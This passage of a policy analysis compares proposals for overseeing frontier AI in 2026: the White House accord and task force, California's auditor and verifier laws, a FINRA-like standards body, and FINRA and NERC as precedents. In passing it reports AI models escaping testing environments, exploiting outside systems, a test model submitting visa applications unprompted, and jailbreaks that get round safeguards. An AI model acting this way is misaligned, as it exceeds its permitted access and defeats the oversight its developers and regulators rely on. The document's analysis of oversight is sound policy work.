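The auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what is intended, so the auditor would need a standard from someone else to judge whether the controls are sufficient. For example, if a company designs a filter to block 80 per cent of requests for help with a cyber-attack, and the filter does so, the auditor could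 truthfully report that it is operating as intended even though a fifth of the requests get through.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings are the nearest thing in the Accord to a standing panel, but its text gives no seats to officials, independent experts or the public. Advisory-committee law probably would not apply if the companies were setting standards for themselves and not advising the government. Any company can also abandon a voluntary standard it dislikes, which gives each one something close to a veto, as unanimity did in the example of the five firms.

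The meetings could still matter a great deal, because the Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. A text that six companies wrote for their own use could then become the basis for rules that also bind their competitors.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the leaders of Microsoft and Amazon were among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both companies had signed the European code of practice, whereas Meta refused the code and signed the Accord. Meta may have preferred the Accord because it lets each company choose its method and no regulator enforces it. But Meta had also complained about legal uncertainty in Europe, and a voluntary agreement creates little of that.

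### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. According to press reports of the charter, his three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Defense Department, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* also lists Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth as members, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants.

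The Force is not a standing panel in the sense used here, because it has a short deadline and no AI companies appear among its members. The United States has in effect divided a panel's work between companies, which meet to write standards, and officials, who meet to decide what the government should do about those standards.

The White House did not publish the charter when it announced the Force, and public knowledge of its contents comes mainly from a copy that the *Wall Street Journal* and *Politico* obtained, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The Force must report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, within 120 days on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. The Force may also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify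 the government of security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

The task force adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started the period for completing its report (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Counting from that day, the report is due on 12 February 2027. The members also agreed to commission a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

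The White House's account of the meeting, in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, includes a plan for a system through which laboratories would warn the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and other problems. It mentions no discussion of new laws or rules. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Michael is to build the warning system, while Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

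The four leaders warned companies that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated. Unlike the incident-reporting rules in the European code, the warning set no deadline for notification. If a company informed Washington after a week, it and an official could disagree about whether that was prompt, with no written rule to settle the dispute. A deadline in the new warning system would fix this quickly, and the European experience suggests that companies can accept one.

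Kupor has described a larger role for the state than the Accord does. In a television interview on 12 October, he suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Clayton has pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. A separate plan would go much further by creating an industry-funded body under the Commission.

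These are the views of individual leaders, and the Force has not adopted them as policy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised it for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress. The quick end of the Homeland Security board gives her objection some support, because another president could end the task force and its working group just as quickly.

### The dates agreed on 3 December

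Members of the Force met representatives of all six signatories on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the Accord. They agreed on several dates, according to the White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House listed Musk's company as SpaceX.

| Commitment | Date | What an outsider could check | What is left to the company |
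|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team exists, if the company identifies it | Its size, budget and authority |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name and starting date, if the company discloses them | The choice of auditor, its access and what it examines |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement appeared | What the process contains |
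| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | Whether a document exists, if the company publishes it | Apparently the standards themselves |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027, as an aim | Whether it met, if the company says so | The definition of independence and the depth of the review |

The promised announcement is the easiest to check, because it has either been made by the date or not. Hiring an auditor is nearly as easy to check. Both come close to being requirements in the sense used here, but they only require a company to make an announcement and sign a contract, and specify almost nothing about how safe a model must be.

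Two companies could both meet the commitment to hire an external auditor by 31 December but give their auditors very different access. One might give its auditor an unreleased model, with the safeguards off, for six weeks, while the other might hire a firm to spend two days reading its policies. This difference in access could matter more than whether a company hires an auditor at all.

Drafters could easily make the commitment more precise by requiring that the auditor have at least 20 working days with the final model, choose its own tests and publish a summary that the company cannot edit. An outsider could check all three conditions. The companies could agree to them without deciding how much risk is acceptable, which other drafters have found the hardest question.

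The order of the dates is also a problem. Companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor may start work without standards to audit against. The board committee is to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so a committee that met in mid-January could satisfy its deadline by reviewing the company's plans.

It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. A common minimum would be a step towards a shared requirement, but it would also raise the near-veto problem. Separate minimums would be much like the safety policies that most of these companies already publish.

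The Accord sets no penalty for missing a date. The FTC could still have a role, because federal law lets it act against companies that deceive customers. PYMNTS reported that the agency was consulting in July 2026 on when claims about an AI system's accuracy, objectivity or suitability become deceptive. The FTC could easily pursue a company that falsely announced it had hired an independent auditor. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to challenge, because the FTC would first have to establish what the word meant.

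The meeting on 3 December also produced a statement in which members of the Force and the companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", CNA reports. That may well be correct, but the public would want to know who examined the evidence and whether any of them worked for the companies that made the discoveries.

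The companies' minimum standards are due 12 days before the Force's own report on standards for advanced models. If both sides meet their deadlines, officials could use the companies' standards as a first draft and add the missing numbers, or recommend them largely unchanged.

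## California's proposed threshold board and its later verification law

California has twice considered giving a permanent body a role in AI safety rules, and both times it ended up with something weaker. In 2024 the Legislature passed a bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models, but the governor vetoed it. In 2026 legislators dropped a planned standards commission from a bill on AI auditing and left its work to a state agency.

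### The Board of Frontier Models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. From January 2026, a nine-member board would have approved rules updating these duties.

| Seats | Appointed by |
|---|---|
| One member of the open-source community, which shares models for others to use and change | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
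| One member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
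| Two members with no specified background | Senate Rules Committee |

Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in an entity the board regulated. An employee of OpenAI or Google would almost certainly have been ineligible. The industry member would probably have come from a company too small for the law to cover, or from one that built products on other companies' models. Frontier developers would have had to make their case as outside stakeholders, whose views the drafters had to consider.

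The board would have been more exposed to political than commercial pressure. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, and whoever appointed a member could have dismissed them at will. A governor who disliked a threshold could have removed a majority of the board, although the Senate would have had to confirm the replacements.

The Government Operations Agency, a state department, would have drafted the texts, and the board would have approved or rejected them. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a panel drafts and a public authority adopts. The board could have rejected a threshold it thought too lenient, but it could not have substituted its own.

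Each year, starting by January 2027, the agency would have updated the scope threshold and issued binding rules for auditors and guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The guidance could have covered testing in detail, but developers would only have had to consider it. The bill did not require the board to approve a capability threshold or a pass mark.

Even the scope threshold was only partly open to change. SB 1047 covered a new model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The agency and the board could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold, which was adjusted only for inflation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, answering critics of an earlier version, pointed out that only new legislation could alter the $100 million figure. The fixed figure protected small developers, but it would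 have let larger training runs fall outside the law as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million and the price then halved, a run of that size would cost $50 million, and the law would cover only runs above 2 × 10^26 operations. Lowering the computing threshold would not bring the smaller runs back in.

### Objections to the bill and the veto

Critics of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Anthropic and California's Chamber of Commerce, according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. Their objections included that the bill focused too much on catastrophic harms and could hurt small open-source developers. These objections concerned which harms and firms the bill covered. TechYes mentions only one concession about the board, a change to its membership requirements.

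The bill would also have made developers' legal liability clearer, and several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Legislators had already replaced possible criminal penalties with civil ones and narrowed the Attorney General's powers. Under the final text, the Attorney General could still sue over a violation that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the limits would be $20 million and $60 million, plus damages.

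None of this depended on the board. The Legislature could have kept the board and dropped the penalties, or done the opposite.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. Jackson (2025) writes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that he mainly objected to the bill covering all large models, whatever their risk, instead of high-risk models of every size.

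Newsom's complaint was about the scope threshold, and it affects the case for the board only indirectly. The board could have approved a different computing threshold, but it had no power to replace computing with a measure of risk, so it could not have fixed the fault he saw. A broader mandate would have answered him better than abolishing the board.

### How SB 53 keeps its definitions current

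After the veto, Newsom set up a temporary working group of experts, which took advice from more than 60 others. According to Jackson, the group agreed in its June 2025 report that size alone was a poor guide to which models need regulating, and it supported mandatory third-party evaluation.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which CalMatters describes as a compromise that requires transparency instead of regulatory control. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but the law has no equivalent of the Board of Frontier Models. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law each year, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

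An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Under the signed law, a recommendation changes nothing until the Legislature passes a new bill. If the department recommended a lower threshold in January and legislators agreed that autumn, the change would normally take effect the following January. Requiring a vote makes the threshold more legitimate because elected representatives are accountable for it, but the definitions could stay out of date for years if the Legislature is divided or busy with other matters.

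### Who writes the criteria for verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates as competent to assess the risks of AI. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. But a later executive order moved some deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

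The June 2026 draft analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) still included a Standards and Safety Commission, but the law does not. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must report their findings to the Legislature, but it does not have to follow them or explain why it departed from them.

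Requiring the engineers to come from competing companies is a useful safeguard. If one company claims that a test would take a year to prepare, a rival's engineer may know that it takes a month. The requirement helps less when all the companies want the same thing, such as cheap audits. The law sets no balance between engineers and safety experts and has no conflict-of-interest rule for working group members.

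These criteria also apply to the verifier rather than the model. An applicant must show its qualifications and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency can refuse an applicant with poor methods, but the law does not require verifiers to use the same tests or thresholds. Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, has since called on governments and companies such as Anthropic and Google to create standards committees, partly to help evaluators do their jobs properly, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

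### What a developer gains

The main legal benefit of an audit is as evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system, where an audit under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer whose model helped an attacker could cite the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and the victim could reply that the audit was superficial.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed the original version of the bill, which gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body had certified. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but an even stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier, because a certificate would have ended the case. The signed law offers a weaker benefit that lets a court consider how good the audit was.

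It may still be worth having. In the week the state released its November recommendations, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyber-attacks by the company's agents.

### Which ties to developers are barred

The two laws regulate conflicts of interest differently. SB 813 lists matters that the agency must consider when it designates a verifier. AB 1405, whose signed text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets rules for anyone who conducts a "covered" audit, which assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell such audits, so a designated verifier that sells them must meet both sets of rules.

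| Tie to the developer | SB 813: designated verifiers | AB 1405: registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for the audit | Allowed at market rates, but not if it depends on the result | Reasonable pay allowed |
| Other financial or business interests | Verifier should identify and manage them | Barred if likely to impair independence or objectivity |
| Auditor's own earlier work for the developer | No specific rule | Auditor may not evaluate it |
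| Recent job with the developer | No specific rule | Barred for 12 months if the person had material responsibility for the matter under audit |
| Future job with the developer | No specific rule | No seeking or accepting one during the audit |

Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

The rule on auditors' future jobs became weaker as the bill went through the Legislature. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from accepting a job with the audited company within 12 months of completing the audit. Under the signed text, the ban ends with the audit, so an auditor may begin negotiating for a job with the company immediately afterward. This does little to remove the incentive to be lenient during the audit in the hope of a job offer.

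### Choosing the most lenient verifier

The developer chooses and pays the verifier, so verifiers compete for the developer's business. That competition could reward verifiers that develop faster or more accurate tests, but it could also reward those that find fewer problems.

Two hypothetical verifiers, P and Q, test whether a model can break into a simulated network. P makes 50 attempts and Q makes 10. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, P will report no break-ins about 8 per cent of the time and Q about 60 per cent of the time. Even if both are honest, competent and free of any financial tie beyond their fee, a developer that wants a clean report will prefer Q, and P may have to make fewer attempts to stay in business.

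SB 813's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this. Q earns the same fee whatever it finds, but it still wants the next contract. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

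The law relies on the state to supervise the verifiers. The agency examines each verifier's proposed methods before designating it, and must create procedures for suspending or removing verifiers that ignore appropriate standards or have conflicts that impair their independence. Each verifier must also send the agency and the Legislature an annual summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its funding. An attentive official could notice that Q makes far fewer attempts than P and add a minimum number to the criteria.

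Whether this works depends mostly on what the agency writes, since the statute sets no minimum number of attempts or level of effort. Developers can also avoid strict verifiers by not using a designated verifier at all. Outsiders will find it hard to compare results because AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the audited company but does not require anyone to publish it.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. On that view, the voluntary scheme matters mainly because it creates a supply of qualified auditors before the state requires audits.

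### The November 2026 recommendations

Nine days after signing the two bills, Newsom asked for proposals to strengthen the state's laws. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and he released it on 18 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the state's emergency services office and outside experts. Random Lengths News, which carries the governor's announcement, names four expert advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It lists no current post at a frontier developer for any of them.

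The report recommends that the state, not companies, set mandatory baseline standards for developers. Developers would also have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give their unredacted findings to regulators.

The governor's announcement justifies state standards by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. It adds that companies increasingly use AI to create new models, which could make the technology harder for people to understand and control, and that the federal government has left companies to police themselves. The incidents are good evidence that some companies' own controls were inadequate. But the case for having the state write the standards also depends on an agency with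 enough expertise to write better ones than the companies do, and California would have to build much of that expertise.

Several recommendations would strengthen parts of the existing laws:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours.
- The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that was not independent or expert enough.
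- Officials could order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and the developer could challenge the order in court.
- The state would consider having officials assign verifiers to developers.

Assigning verifiers to developers would be the most direct remedy for the problem of P and Q, because a developer could no longer reward Q with another contract. But a developer's result would still depend partly on which verifier it was assigned, unless the state's standard also fixed the number of attempts and the testing effort.

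The report also recommends a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. This could discourage thorough testing, because more expensive audits would incur a larger surcharge. At a hypothetical rate of 10 per cent, a developer would pay an extra $200,000 on a $2 million audit and $20,000 on a $200,000 audit. A charge based on revenue would raise money without making careful audits more expensive.

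The recommendations have no legal force, and most would need new legislation. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably decide whether to sign them.

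## The proposal for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body for the whole United States that would write the tests and examine the most capable AI models. California's new laws instead let developers choose their verifier, and each verifier uses its own tests. AI companies would pay most of the proposed body's costs, and the federal government would oversee it. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers.

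### What the essay settles

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes the main parts of the design but leaves nearly all the numbers for the standards body to set.

| Element | What the essay proposes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | How many seats there are, who fills them and how many go to developers |
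| Funding | Substantial, and mostly from industry | What each company pays and whether it can stop paying |
| Scope threshold | Scores on benchmarks that the body chooses and updates | The benchmarks and the scores |
| Review | Developers share a model up to 30 days before release | Any minimum period |
| Subjects of the tests | Cyber, biological and other severe dangers, deception, and attempts to bypass safeguards | The pass mark |
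| Revision | Perhaps every quarter at first | Whether anyone outside the body must approve a revision |
| Authors of the tests | The body in consultation with developers, and later the body alone, using held-out tests | When the change happens |
| Legal force | Voluntary at first, then a condition of sale in the United States | Who decides that the tests work well enough |

The threshold for coverage is based on a model's ability, so a developer could not avoid review by training a strong model cheaply. The same rules could apply to foreign models and to models whose weights anyone can download, while weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

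But Hassabis also wants the benchmarks to keep pace with AI's progress, which could exempt dangerous models from review. Suppose the threshold for review is a score of 60 on a hacking test this year and 75 next year, because the best models have improved. A model that scores 65 would be reviewed if it came out this year but not if it came out next year, even though it could do the same damage unless defenders had fixed the relevant flaws in the meantime. The body could avoid this by replacing tests that have become too easy while keeping the level of ability that triggers a review the same.

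Developers would help write the first tests, so they would know the questions. Hassabis treats this as temporary, since the body would build its own technical staff and eventually write held-out tests without the developers.

The essay's "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, as in the June executive order. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule.

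Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough. Competitors who agreed to a slowdown by themselves would risk an antitrust suit, so this power would depend heavily on federal oversight.

The companies the body would test mostly liked the idea. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling it "excellent". Their support makes the plan easier to carry out, but it is little evidence of how strict the tests would be, because they gave it before anyone had proposed a pass mark.

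### The plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission

Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give AI companies and financial firms, which were worried about cyber-attacks, a larger part in setting safety standards.

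The plan was partly a response to complaints that the government was acting unpredictably. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these interventions excessive. A standards body with written tests would at least tell developers in advance what they had to show. But officials had not settled which tests the body would use, who would fund it or what role the SEC would play.

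Kahn writes that only the SEC has explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them, but Congress has given the Federal Trade Commission a similar role in horseracing and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission one in electricity. Congress created each of those roles through a law for that industry. The SEC's present powers concern securities, so a body that could keep an AI model off the market would probably need a law of its own.

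The administration had announced no decision on the plan by early December. In September, Bessent told a House committee that the large laboratories must not achieve regulatory capture, and he opposed exempting them from liability (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Neither remark rules out the plan he had worked on. Also in September, Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the body in the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official. Either the plan had changed since July or one of the accounts is wrong.

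The White House then endorsed self-policing in its September accord with six companies. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, who chairs the federal task force, might permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security, so the idea had not been dropped. But the commitments from the task force's December meeting, as listed in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), concern each company's own safety team, auditor and board committee, and do not include a common standards body.

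### Anthropic's case for government authority

Anthropic wants the government itself to be able to stop a dangerous release. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework under which large developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyber-attacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish the results and engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would publish an opinion on whether the developer's claims were sound.

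A government agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe that safeguards had not removed.

According to Axios's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a federal agency that could block a release from the first day. The framework is more tentative and offers several options, including a lighter start, a rule that the agency may act only on the listed grounds, and a requirement to go to court.

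Anthropic and Hassabis disagree about more than how strong the regulator should be. Hassabis would centralise the tests and make them binding later. Anthropic would let the government act against a model early on, but leave most of the testing to developers and evaluators. Neither proposes a pass mark for the tests.

The two proposals also differ in which developers they cover. Anthropic's rules would cover a developer whose models need more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and which either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget built one of the world's best hacking models, Hassabis's body would review the model, but Anthropic's framework would not cover the start-up. Anthropic's framework would cover a huge company with a mediocre model trained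 on 2 × 10^25 operations, but Hassabis's body would not review that model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may make sense later, as training becomes cheaper.

In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

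Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents disclosed had caused harm on that scale. The bill concerns what a model might do, so a court would not have to wait for deaths to occur. Still, showing that a disaster is imminent is far harder than showing that a model failed a test. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

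### FINRA's rules and its record

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Its staff draft a rule, often with advice from committees of members, and its board approves the text. FINRA then files the rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with securities law. The SEC normally has 45 days to decide or open a fuller review, which can extend the total to 240 days. Fee changes and some minor rules take effect as soon as FINRA files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

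The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. If an AI body set its pass mark too low, a supervisor with the same power could raise it, provided its staff could tell the mark was too low.

FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports a continuing worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests shift and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. For example, a governor with no industry ties when appointed might later hope for a job in the industry.

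The by-laws also divide the industry's elected seats by firm size, with three for small firms, one for medium-sized and three for large. This prevents the largest brokers from taking every elected seat. An AI body could similarly reserve seats for small and open-source developers, whose interests differ from those of the frontier companies.

#### Evidence of leniency

Kahn cites several criticisms of FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over individual investors. Whistleblowers say it does little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

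Bennett's criticism carries the most weight because he ran the system he is criticising. It also applies to AI, since a $10 million fine will not deter a developer that expects to earn $500 million from releasing a model two months early.

FINRA can label high-risk firms "restricted". It applied the label to no firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so its clients may benefit from findings against brokers. Firms can also argue against the label and get one chance to shed staff with bad records, so the absence of restricted firms after a year could mean that some had improved. The finding is suggestive, but less damaging than Bennett's.

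#### The defence

FINRA has sometimes imposed large penalties. In 2021 it fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million more, the largest penalty in FINRA's history. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary records, which lets investors avoid the worst brokers without waiting for enforcement.

A stronger defence is that direct government supervision can mean fewer inspections. The SEC supervises many investment advisers without a self-regulatory organisation. Around 2011 it was examining fewer than one in ten of them a year, while it and FINRA together examined more than half of brokerage firms. Frequent inspections can still be lenient, but a strict regulator may also miss problems if it inspects a firm only once a decade. The same trade-off applies to AI because testing frontier models requires expensive staff and a great deal of computing,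 which Congress may not fund.

### How the electricity industry votes on its own standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) gives industry a more direct role than FINRA does, because companies vote on each standard. The power industry founded NERC in 1968, after a major blackout, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. In 2005 Congress provided for binding standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write them.

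A team drawn largely from the industry drafts a standard and publishes it for comment. A ballot pool then votes in up to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. NERC counts the share of votes in favour within each segment, so 100 generating companies do not outweigh 20 large customers, although a segment with fewer than ten voters counts for less. Under the long-standing rules, the standard passes the ballot if three-quarters of the pool takes part and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour. NERC's independent board must then adopt the standard before FERC considers it.

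FERC may approve the standard or send it back. It may also order NERC to address a particular problem, but it may not write the standard itself. The law requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition.

#### Which assets were critical

FERC approved NERC's first eight mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008. They required companies to protect the computers essential to their "critical assets", meaning equipment whose loss would affect the reliability of the grid. Each company chose its own method for deciding which assets were critical, and a company that found none had very few other obligations under the standards.

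FERC saw the weakness when it approved the standards, and it ordered NERC to arrange outside review of the companies' lists and to remove wording that let companies rely on "reasonable business judgment". But FERC could not make the changes itself, so the industry's text took effect while NERC worked on a revision.

In April 2009, Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry about a survey covering the second half of 2008. Only 31 per cent of the separate companies that replied had identified at least one critical asset, and 23 per cent had identified a critical computer system. Among companies that owned or operated power plants, 29 per cent had identified a critical asset.

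These figures are for companies rather than equipment, and many small utilities own nothing that the wider grid depends on. Even so, Assante suspected that companies had left out assets that qualified. Engineers were used to asking whether the grid could survive the loss of one plant, but an attacker could disable many plants at once through a shared weakness. He urged companies to assume each asset was critical until they found reasons to rule it out.

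#### Fixed criteria

NERC eventually replaced the companies' own methods with fixed criteria. One covers a power plant's shared control systems if an attack on them could quickly affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation. Another covers transmission equipment that operates at 500 kilovolts or above.

Suppose a company runs a plant with four 500-megawatt units on a single control system. Under the 2008 standard, the company could leave the plant off its list by arguing that the grid had enough spare capacity to lose all 2,000 megawatts. Under the fixed criterion, the control system counts because 2,000 megawatts is above the 1,500-megawatt threshold, regardless of the grid's spare capacity.

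The company can still avoid meeting the criterion by splitting the control system in two. Each half then runs 1,000 megawatts, which is too little to meet the criterion, though lighter rules still apply. The split improves safety because one break-in can now stop only half the plant, but an attacker who breaks into both systems can still stop all 2,000 megawatts. A fixed criterion removes a company's discretion over its list, but it also gives the company a reason to redesign its equipment to stay below the threshold.

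FERC approved a set of fixed criteria in 2012, but it never took effect. A revised set, approved in November 2013, took effect in July 2016, 87 months after Assante's letter. AI tests on Hassabis's quarterly schedule would be revised 29 times in that period.

The European code lets AI developers define the risk tiers that trigger their own duties, which is much the same freedom the 2008 standard gave power companies. Hassabis would have the standards body define the benchmarks, which is closer to NERC's later criteria. However, NERC was also a shared standards body, and its industry voters approved the weak 2008 standard. Since 2011, NERC's board has been able to bypass a failed ballot when FERC has ordered action on a problem. An AI standards body that let developers vote would need a similar power from the start.

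### Who pays for the tests

Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded tester to a credit-rating agency. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid agencies to rate them, and the ratings were far too generous. The comparison only partly fits, because a bond issuer could take its business to another agency, while AI developers would face a single body. But a developer could still threaten to withdraw. If five developers each paid a fifth of the budget and one left after a bad result, the body would have to cut its spending by a fifth or ask the other four for more.

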